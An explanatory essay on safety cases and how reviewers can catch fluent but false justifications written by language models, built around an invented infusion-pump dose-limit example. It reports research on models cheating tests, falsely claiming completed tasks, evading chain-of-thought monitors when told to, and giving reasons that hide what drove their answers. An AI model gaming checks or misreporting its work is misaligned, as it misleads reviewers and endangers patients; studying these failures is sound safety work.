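# Convincing but Wrong: Language Model Justifications in Safety Cases and How Reviewers Can Detect Them

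## Safety cases, justifications and a worked example

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer of a reactor, aircraft or medical device writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a regulator or board uses it to decide whether the system may go into service. Language models now write code, tests for that code, and explanations of why both are adequate. These explanations can be fluent, specific and false even if nobody meant to mislead, and a safety case that cites a false explanation will contain the same error.

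Safety cases originated in Britain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in the UK nuclear industry to 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the older approach in energy, petrochemicals and transport was to follow design rules, and that after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s critics doubted that this made developers think through the safety of their own system as a whole. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the reader presumes the system unsafe until the argument shows that the risk is acceptable. A list of standards met or tests performed does not establish that by itself.

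Aviation and defence adopted the method, and medicine did so later. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends but does not require a safety case for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids to patients at a controlled rate (*Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, 2014). FDA made the recommendation in response to injuries and recalls involving software errors, failed alarms and pumps that delivered too much or too little fluid. It believed better design checks could have avoided many of these problems.

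Safety cases are newest in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Interest dates from about 2024, when Buhl and colleagues proposed them and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

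Some safety engineers think AI safety cases depart from their own method. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because testing found nothing bad, whereas an aero-engine maker argues from decisions made throughout design. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the related complaint that safety cases can give false assurance because they are hard to write well and to review. They add that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, though most practitioners think it does.

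### Claims, arguments and evidence

The FDA divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is information in the form of test data, analyses, established facts or expert opinion. The argument connects the evidence to the claim and includes the "reasoning (inference, rationale) that the evidence is adequate to satisfy the claim". A top claim such as "the pump is safe for use on patients" rests on narrower claims, which are divided further until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to settle it.

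Buhl and colleagues divide the same material slightly differently and list scope as a separate component, because an argument about one deployment may not hold for another. In their sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the risk is unacceptable if the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more is at least 10⁻⁷ a year. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities to cause such an event, and the evidence includes evaluation results and reports from outside testers.

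*Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) uses a courtroom comparison to show why a safety case needs an argument as well as evidence. A jury that hears an argument for guilt but sees no evidence will have doubts, and one that is shown fingerprints without an argument will struggle to tell what they have to do with the defendant.

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and colleagues developed at the University of York. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, maintains the standard for GSN. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim. The argument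 is drawn as a tree, with each claim in a rectangle and arrows running down to the claims that support it. The arrows end at circles, which hold references to evidence. Parallelograms show how the author has divided a claim (say, hazard by hazard), rounded rectangles hold context, and ovals hold assumptions. A small diamond under a claim marks it as unfinished.

Weinstock and Goodenough work through a safety case for an imaginary pump that runs on a battery while the patient walks around. One claim is that alarms go off between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. The obvious evidence is test results in which the alarms went off in that interval. But old batteries lose power faster than new ones, and a heavier electrical load drains either kind sooner. The results therefore support the claim only if the testers used a mixture of new and worn batteries under different loads, and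 somebody has to state and show that they did. Somebody also has to settle whether 10 minutes gives a busy nurse time to reach the pump, and even perfect test results would not help with that.

### Where a justification sits and how it can fail

The explanation of why the battery tests support the alarm claim is a justification. The artefact is what the justification is about, which may be source code, a test suite, a log or a measurement. On the GSN diagram, a justification belongs at the bottom of the tree, between the circle and the rectangle above it, where there is often only an arrow. GSN has an element called "Justification", which Astah's software manual *Model Elements in GSN* describes as a statement of rationale. A justification in the wider sense can also be in something the safety case cites, such as a test report, a code comment or the description of a proposed code change.

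Safety cases sometimes leave out the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues point to an AI safety case template that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. Readers then have to supply the reasoning themselves, and may infer more than the evidence supports.

When the step is there, it can go wrong in three ways. Suppose that the battery tests used new batteries only.

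- *Misstated artefact.* The justification says that the testers used new and worn batteries. This is false, and the test log shows it.
- *Unsupported step.* The justification says, correctly, that every test on new batteries passed, and concludes that the alarm will give 10 minutes' warning on any battery. The description of the tests is accurate. The claim does not follow from it.
- *Omitted doubt.* An engineer has noted in the design file that worn batteries discharge faster. The justification reports the passing tests and leaves the note out.

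Reviewers need a different method to find each of the three faults. They can find a misstated artefact by comparing the text with the log, which is fairly mechanical. That comparison won't reveal an unsupported step, because the stated facts are all correct, so the reviewer has to ask what else could be true given those facts. An omitted doubt leaves no trace in the text, so the reviewer has to look at other records. The categories can overlap. The engineer's note, had it been included, would also have undermined the step from new batteries to all batteries. Its absence counts as an omission because somebody already knew about the problem.

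Safety engineers call a doubt of this sort a defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step from one to the other. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a small drone. The claim is that the drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission, and the defeater, phrased as an "unless" clause, is that the battery monitor is inaccurate or out of calibration. Analysts write the defeater into the safety case next to what it challenges, so that whoever maintains the case has to answer it or openly accept it. In a rendering of the GSN standard by fortiss, a research institute, a defeater may challenge a claim, a piece of evidence, a strategy, an assumption or a statement of context.

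A defeater must be specific enough for someone to investigate and settle. "The monitor might be out of calibration" qualifies because someone can test the monitor, but "The drone might fail" is too vague.

### Test oracles and coverage

A software test runs a program on some input and compares what happens with what should happen. The test oracle is the part that defines what should happen. For a calculator, it might specify that 2 + 2 gives 4. If the oracle is wrong, a passing test shows only that the program makes the same mistake, so it matters where the oracle came from. If the test's author copied it from the program's existing behaviour instead of working it out from the requirement, it only records what the program does and is not an independent check.

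Coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that a test suite executes. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision, so a single if-else has two, and a suite that takes both has full branch coverage. A tool can compute coverage with little effort and no human judgement, and the result reveals code that no test has executed. But coverage counts only execution, so a suite with wrong oracles, or none, could still score 100%.

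### The infusion pump

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. It concerns a pump with a button that lets the patient request an extra dose of a painkiller. Weinstock and Goodenough note that real pumps of this type must prevent an overdose when a patient presses too often. The FDA's list of pump hazards includes over-delivery and excessive extra doses after too many requests. The safety requirement for the invented pump is that it never gives more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes.

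The programmer, human or model, implements the limit like this:

```
if given_since_clock_hour_began + dose > 10:
    refuse
else:
    deliver
```

The code resets its running total every hour on the hour, but the requirement applies to any 60-minute period. A patient who requests 9 mg just before 11:00 and another 9 mg just after therefore gets both doses.

| Time | Dose requested | Total the code checks | Total over the last 60 minutes | What the code does |
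|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:59 | 9 mg | 9 mg | 9 mg | delivers |
| 11:01 | 9 mg | 9 mg | 18 mg | delivers |

That is 18 mg in two minutes. The worst case is 20 mg, because a 60-minute period can overlap two clock hours and the code allows up to 10 mg in each.

The pump's test suite has two tests, each with all its doses within one clock hour. In the first, the patient has already had 2 mg and asks for 5 mg. Under its oracle, the pump should deliver the dose, since the total would be 7 mg, and it does. In the second, the patient has had 5 mg and asks for 8 mg, which would make 13 mg. Under its oracle, the pump should refuse, and it does. Both oracles match the requirement. Together the tests execute both branches, so branch coverage is 100%.

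A language model then writes the justification: "The test suite achieves full branch coverage of the dose check, which verifies the hourly limit." The safety case cites this sentence to support the claim that the pump never gives more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes. That claim helps support the top claim that the pump is safe for patients.

The failure is an unsupported step. The sentence describes the artefact correctly, since the suite does achieve full branch coverage of the dose check, and a reviewer who reruns the coverage tool will get the same 100%. But it does not follow that the suite "verifies the hourly limit". A correct program would add up the doses of the last 60 minutes, whereas this one adds up the doses since the clock hour began. The two sums are equal whenever all the doses in a test fall within one clock hour, as they do in both tests, so the correct program and the faulty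 one give the same answer. A thousand more passing tests of this kind would still provide no evidence about which program is in the pump.

The ambiguity of "hourly" contributes to the error. The word can mean per clock hour or per any 60 minutes, and the sentence uses it both for what the code does and for what the requirement demands.

Small changes would turn this example into one of the other failures. If the model had written that the tests cover doses on both sides of the hour, it would have misstated the artefact, and anyone who opened the test file could see the error. If a programmer had left a comment beside the counter saying that it resets on the hour and that someone should check this with the clinical team, a model that read the comment and left it out would have omitted a known doubt. The example has no such comment, and nobody on the project has noticed the problem.

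The missing defeater is "unless two doses fall on either side of the hour." A test for it would request 9 mg at 10:59 and 9 mg at 11:01. The oracle, taken from the requirement, would be that the pump must refuse the second dose. The present code fails that test. Adding the test would leave coverage at 100%, which is one reason engineers also use mutation testing, in which they make small deliberate changes to a program and count how many the tests detect.

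## The theoretical argument: why the errors that pass review are convincing ones

A reviewer could easily accept the coverage sentence about the infusion pump, because the half that a tool can check is true. There are three theoretical reasons to expect that language models will tend to make errors of this kind. First, models learn to write likely text, and nothing in that training compares a sentence with the artefact it describes. Developers then train the models on approval, which rewards whatever reviewers accept. Finally, reviewers remove the errors they can see, so most of the remaining errors are undetectable to them.

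### Likely text and true text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it minimises

−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula has no term for whether the sentence is true. If "which verifies" often follows "achieves full branch coverage" in the training text, the model learns to continue that way, and the continuation is as likely for a faulty pump as for a sound one.

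In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued that text produced like this is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In a passage quoted in the Language Log post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts but does try to deceive people about what he is doing. A program may have no intentions at all, so the three philosophers distinguished "hard" bullshit, which includes that deception, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and they apply the label to its true sentences as well as its false ones.

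Fisher (2024) doubts that something without a mind can be indifferent, or can say anything, any more than the wind says "shhh" when it whistles through trees. She therefore defines bullshitting by a model's procedure instead of its mental state. A model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing the content of its answer for truth. A model that checks its answer against an outside source, or passes a sum to a calculator, is not bullshitting, even if the source is poor and the answer is false. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described one in detail and dated it to the summer of 1992. A month later, its answer to the same question was that no such event was on record, although she notes that other users could still obtain false versions.

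Fisher's test separates two claims in the pump sentence. If the model ran the coverage tool before writing, the tool checked the claim of "full branch coverage". But nothing checked the claim "verifies the hourly limit", because no tool in the example compares the tests with the requirement.

The strongest reply to the Glasgow argument is that predicting words does not mean ignoring truth. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, compares a model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and later fine-tuning. Routledge also thinks that bullshit in Frankfurt's sense requires an ulterior motive, which chatbots lack. An actor rehearsing a script, for example, is indifferent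 to its truth but is not bullshitting. In his journal article *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that earlier replies, including Fisher's, miss the Glasgow argument or answer only part of it.

Routledge is right that a training objective can leave truth out and still produce mostly true sentences. But his example is a fact that thousands of people have written down, whereas nobody has written about the dose counter in this particular pump, so general text about test suites is a poor guide to it. A model with the source code and the test file in its input has much more information, and the likely continuation then depends on what those files contain. The first step of the argument therefore supports only the modest conclusion that next-token training does not by itself make a model check a justification. How often the justification is false has to be measured.

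It would be useful to know whether a model that writes a false justification holds a contrary belief or no relevant belief, but present methods can't settle this reliably. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they apparently believed. Three of the detectors, which used the models' internal activations or output probabilities, did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. The fourth, which judged the reasoning a model writes before answering, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. Part of that score came from Cooney's method of verifying the models' beliefs, which favoured beliefs visible in the written reasoning.

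### Training on approval

After next-token training, developers usually train a model on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Often a second model, trained to predict people's ratings, supplies most of the scores. Either way, the reward measures approval, which is a reliable sign of correctness only when the rater can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

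Suppose that raters approve 90% of correct justifications, 80% of subtly wrong ones and 5% of obviously wrong ones. (These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are invented.) A model that replaces obviously wrong justifications with subtly wrong ones raises its approval rate by 75 percentage points, which is most of the available reward. Replacing the subtly wrong ones with correct ones adds only 10 more.

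Making a wrong justification more persuasive may be easier than correcting it. To correct the pump justification, a model would have to detect that the code resets its total on the hour, but it could make the justification more persuasive just by writing a more specific and confident sentence. A model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate if some wrong answers get almost as much approval as right ones, even when raters are careful and neither the developer nor the model intends it.

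### What review leaves behind

Review has a similar effect on a finished batch of work. Let p be the share of justifications that are wrong before review. Let f be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong items that the reviewer accepts as correct, and let a be the share of correct items that the reviewer accepts. The chance that an accepted item is wrong is then

pf / (pf + (1 − p)a)

The numerator counts the wrong items that get through and the denominator counts everything that gets through.

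If 200 of 1,000 justifications are wrong (p = 0.2) and a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones (a = 0.9), 720 correct justifications pass. With a false acceptance rate of 30%, 60 wrong ones also pass, so 60 of the 780 accepted justifications are wrong, or 7.7%. With a rate of 50%, 100 of 820 are wrong, or 12.2%. Without any review, 20% would be wrong.

For a given p, the formula's result depends only on the ratio of f to a. If a reviewer becomes stricter but reduces acceptance of right and wrong items by the same proportion, less material passes and its quality stays the same. If f equals a, the result is p, and the review has provided no information.

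A single false acceptance rate hides differences between kinds of error. Suppose that 80 of 100 wrong justifications are obvious and 20 are subtle, and that reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Then 4 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones pass review, so the subtle share rises from a fifth to four fifths. The same would happen with a human author, because it is the reviewers who filter out the obvious errors.

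A second, equally able reviewer working independently would reduce the 20 survivors to about 13. That is 35% of the remaining errors, compared with the 80% the first reviewer removed, because most of the easy ones are already gone. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same subtle errors as the first, the improvement is even smaller.

Now suppose training shifts the mix to 20 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones. One obvious error and 64 subtle ones pass review. The reviewers catch each kind at the same rate as before, but their overall false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 65%. With p and a as above, the share of accepted justifications that are wrong rises from 5.3% to 15.3%.

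That comparison holds the number of wrong justifications fixed, so it ignores any reduction that training brings about. In the simplest kind of training on approval, a model imitates the drafts that reviewers accepted. Suppose that of 1,000 drafts, 160 are obviously wrong, 40 are subtly wrong and 800 are correct, and that reviewers accept 8, 32 and 720 of them respectively. A model that reproduced this accepted set would still make four subtle errors for every obvious one, but only 5.3% of its drafts would be wrong.

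| Author of the drafts | Wrong before review | False acceptance rate | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 20% | 5.3% |
| Shifted mix, as many errors as before | 20% | 65% | 15.3% |
| Model that imitates accepted drafts | 5.3% | 65% | 3.9% |

So training on approval can make errors harder to catch and still leave fewer of them in the accepted work. The accepted work would get worse only if something else changed. People might give the better model harder tasks, which would raise the share of wrong drafts again. Or reinforcement learning might lead the model to new convincing errors instead of just preserving those that got past reviewers before. Both seem plausible to me, but assessing them would take numbers that the formula can't supply.

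Review loses value in either case. It cut the original model's error share from 20% to 5.3%, but it cuts the imitator's only from 5.3% to 3.9%. The statement "an engineer reviewed every justification" therefore supports a safety case much less when the imitator wrote the justifications, even though the engineer did the same work.

### The argument applied to research by AI agents

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute develop the argument for a setting in which mistakes would be especially harmful. They examine a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and then use the results to judge whether the next model is safe. They set deliberate sabotage aside and worry that honest-looking research could contain errors that nobody detects,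 leading people to deploy a dangerous model.

Their argument depends on how hard a task is to supervise. Following the researcher Jan Leike, they call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define how. The problem is fuzzy tasks "for which human judgement is systematically flawed", such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light, despite a lack of evidence for it.

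Work that looks crisp can contain fuzzy judgements. An agent that automatically probes a model for bad behaviour still has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to construct and how to interpret the results. For the pump, measuring branch coverage is crisp, but deciding whether two tests are enough for the hourly limit is fuzzy. The pump is the easier case, because once somebody thinks of the hour boundary, a single test settles the question.

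If people systematically misjudge a task, a model trained on their judgements will learn the same mistakes, and later reviewers will tend to miss them. This training effect is the approval step described above, and Bowkis and colleagues call it "optimisation pressure". They also expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find for reasons unrelated to approval.

Agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might save a test for covert misbehaviour as "scheming_test.py" and so reveal its purpose to the model under test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer looking for human mistakes might not check the filename. The error is easy to correct once someone sees it.

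Volume also matters because agents can produce research quickly, which means more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers to hurry. In the formula, volume alone doesn't change the share of accepted items that are wrong, but haste increases it by raising f. In the earlier calculation, raising f from 30% to 50% increased that share from 7.7% to 12.2%.

Finally, some future arguments may rely on concepts or patterns that people cannot follow at all. A reviewer of such an argument has no means of telling a right one from a wrong one, so f equals a and review achieves nothing. (Their further point about correlated evidence concerns how to combine many outputs, even when each is sound.)

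In most sciences, repeated experiments eventually expose bad judgements. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot depend on this, because the experiment that exposes a bad judgement may be the deployment of a misaligned model. The problem is milder in safety cases for ordinary products. A pump maker can learn from injuries and recalls, but the safety case was meant to prevent them.

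### Which premises have evidence

The paper's argument is qualitative. It gives no estimates of p, f, or the mix of obvious and subtle errors. Some of its premises have also been tested much more thoroughly than others.

Direct evidence shows that current models produce wrong work and misreport it. Bowkis and colleagues point to compelling but false mathematical proofs and to agents that oversell incomplete work. They also cite figures that developers published in April 2026 for impossible coding tasks, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These tasks have no honest solution, so the rates are a poor estimate of p for everyday justifications. The rates also count only behaviour that the evaluators detected, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many present errors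 are relatively easy to catch.

To test the claim that approval training makes wrong answers more acceptable to people, experimenters have compared human judgements of a model's answers before and after RLHF. There is less evidence for the other premises. The filename example shows what an unfamiliar mistake could look like, but not how common such mistakes are. The effect of volume on reviewers is extrapolated from research on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The claim that AI will produce arguments no human can evaluate is a prediction about future systems. The paper's claim about human work is suitably cautious, which is only that reviewed AI research "could" contain more errors than its human equivalent.

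Undetected errors are hard to count because reviewers would have to detect them first. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments in which someone already knows the answer. Non-experts could judge work that an expert can easily mark, or agents could attempt research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Either experiment would give a value for f.

### Rewards that a machine can check

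Developers can train coding models on more than approval. They can run a model's program against tests, or submit its proof to a proof checker, and reward the model for passing. For code, this considerably weakens the second step of the argument, because a persuasive comment doesn't affect whether the program returns the right number.

Machine checking doesn't remove the selection effect, because tests also have a false acceptance rate. The faulty program passes both of the pump's tests every time, so training that rewards a model for passing them doesn't favor the correct program. A proof checker is much stricter about each step, but it checks only the theorem it is given. A valid proof that the pump never gives more than 10 mg in any clock hour wouldn't establish the same limit for the 60 minutes from 10:30 to 11:30. Errors survive machine checking when the tests or the theorem don't cover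 them, and better tests can reduce their number.

Prose about code gets less of this benefit. No standard tool scores the statement that a test suite "verifies the hourly limit", so the statement is either rewarded for winning approval or not rewarded separately. A model could become very good at passing tests while its explanations stayed as unreliable as before, especially since the reason it states may not be the one that produced its answer.

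Some people expect that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also improve performance on fuzzy ones. Current models write well, which might look like evidence for this, but Bowkis and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that people judge writing reliably, so direct feedback on it works. They add that nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over to a hard-to-supervise task without an independent way of marking that task. For the same reason, nobody can show that the skill has not carried over.

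Developers can make part of a justification checkable by requiring it to include a prediction that a machine can test, such as whether the pump refuses the second of two 9 mg requests made on either side of the hour. Rewarding accurate predictions would favour models that describe the program correctly. Someone would still have to decide which predictions the safety claim needs.

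## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

A faithful explanation states the factors that produced the answer. Researchers can't directly observe those factors in a language model, so they usually change something in the input that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention what was changed, the explanation has left out a real cause. Many of these tests examine the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, so they need to know how far they can rely on it.

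OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released in September with the GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the previous model did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall, but OpenAI still concluded that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading the chain of thought.

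Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. Google DeepMind describes its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning is still legible. Anthropic's reports still show some unfaithful thinking, though less in more powerful models. None of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

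A full set of experiments would need at least three tests, because a chain of thought can be unfaithful in different ways. The main concern for justifications is that a model may settle on an answer and then write reasons to fit it. Researchers detect this by planting a cue and checking whether the text mentions it. A model may also benefit from the extra computation involved in writing more words, even though the words don't describe that computation. To detect this, researchers alter parts of the text and see whether performance drops as expected. Finally, the exact wording may carry hidden information, in which case the model performs worse when the text is paraphrased.

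In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, with no written reasoning, completes half of the tasks that take a person a little over three minutes. A programmer might need about that long to notice that the infusion pump's dose counter resets on the hour. They also found that the task length at which models succeed half the time without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year.

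### Cues in messages and cues in files

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) is the most recent broad measurement on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It tested 15 of them, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. A typical task concerned a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and the input also contained evidence of somebody's leanings, such as liberal or conservative. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as an email opened by an agent. It was either a plain summary of the person's preference or raw material from which the model had to infer it.

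Gema and colleagues took the answers that followed the preference and counted how many came with reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer. On all 15 models, this share was lower when the preference arrived through a tool than when it was in the user's message, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). The share was also lower when the model had to infer the preference. These counts measure how often the reasoning mentioned tailoring, but they can't establish that the preference caused each answer.

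Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap in undisclosed use between the two channels for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed use of the user's message rose.

These results matter for software because a coding agent gets much of its information by opening files and running commands. Suppose an agent working on the pump opens meeting notes in which a manager asks for a short test suite. The agent writes two tests and explains that two are enough because they cover both branches. If it behaves like the models in this experiment, it is less likely to mention the manager's wish in its reasoning than if the manager had typed it into the request.

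### Planted hints

The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues biased the prompts for a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others included worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. These cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them.

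In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and measured how often models acknowledged the hints that had influenced their answers. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detail is not a sign of candor. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

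Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models:

1. Ask each of 498 questions without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example by claiming that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option. There were 10,276 of these.
4. Have another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

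The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. It was 79.4% for hints from supposedly unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for claims that the model had given the same answer before.

A safety case is more likely to cite a model's final answer than the reasoning before it. Young searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is a crude measure, and the prompt asked the model to select one option, which may have left little room for an explanation. Still, a reader who saw only the final answers would have missed most of the disclosures.

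The percentages vary widely between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), and 74.8% in Young's. Young used more explicit hints, different judging criteria and perhaps a different version of the model. When Young classified the same responses by a second method, the figure was 94.8%. Comparisons within one study are more informative. Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described a cue's influence only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1. They also present evidence that training against reward models makes responses less faithful, which would fit the earlier argument about approval.

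*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a good reason for it. This explanation is less plausible in Young's test, where every hint pointed to a wrong option. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' responses to standard questions, such as when a model gives the same answer to two logically opposed questions but supports it with different reasoning each time.

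### Comparing the account with the computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to observe the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model whose parts often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how those parts influenced each other. They then checked their findings on the original model. For example, when it was completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

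Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes using this method to study how a model added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic.

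On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When they supplied a hinted answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to produce the intermediate steps. A news account, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, adds that the prompt had asked the model to double-check the supplied solution, and its written steps appeared to do so.

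These examples show that a model's account can differ from its computation, but they don't show how often. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of their prompts, and chose their examples from those successes. Even in those cases, the method captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the cosine calculation could in principle have happened in a part the method missed.

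### Explanations written after the code

None of these experiments asked a model to explain code it had written, so applying their results to code is an inference. But the mechanism is the same. When someone asks a model why its finished program is correct, the model predicts an explanation from the request and the code, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes how the model chose the code.

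Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide evidence on how much such explanations depend on self-knowledge. In one of their tasks, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

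(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80%, for instance, would remove a third of the errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained useful information about how the models decide.

However, another capable model that knew only the question and the answer could write an explanation nearly as useful as the original. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. All five families they tested showed a similar drop, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

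For the pump, this means an explanation can be wrong even when the code is correct. Suppose a better version of the program adds up the doses of the last 60 minutes. A model might still describe it as resetting an hourly counter, because many rate limiters work that way. The patient would be safe, but an engineer who later relied on that description to change the program could introduce the fault. An explanation can also be reassuring when the code is wrong, as the coverage sentence was.

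Mayne and colleagues caution that an average-case measure of explanations may not be enough for safety-critical uses. They found that between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

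### Why a second justification adds little

A reviewer who doubts a model's justification might ask the model for another. The same model generates the second justification, usually with the first in its input, so the second is likely to be consistent with the first, which can happen even if both are false. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that many published tests of faithfulness also measure this kind of consistency rather than faithfulness.

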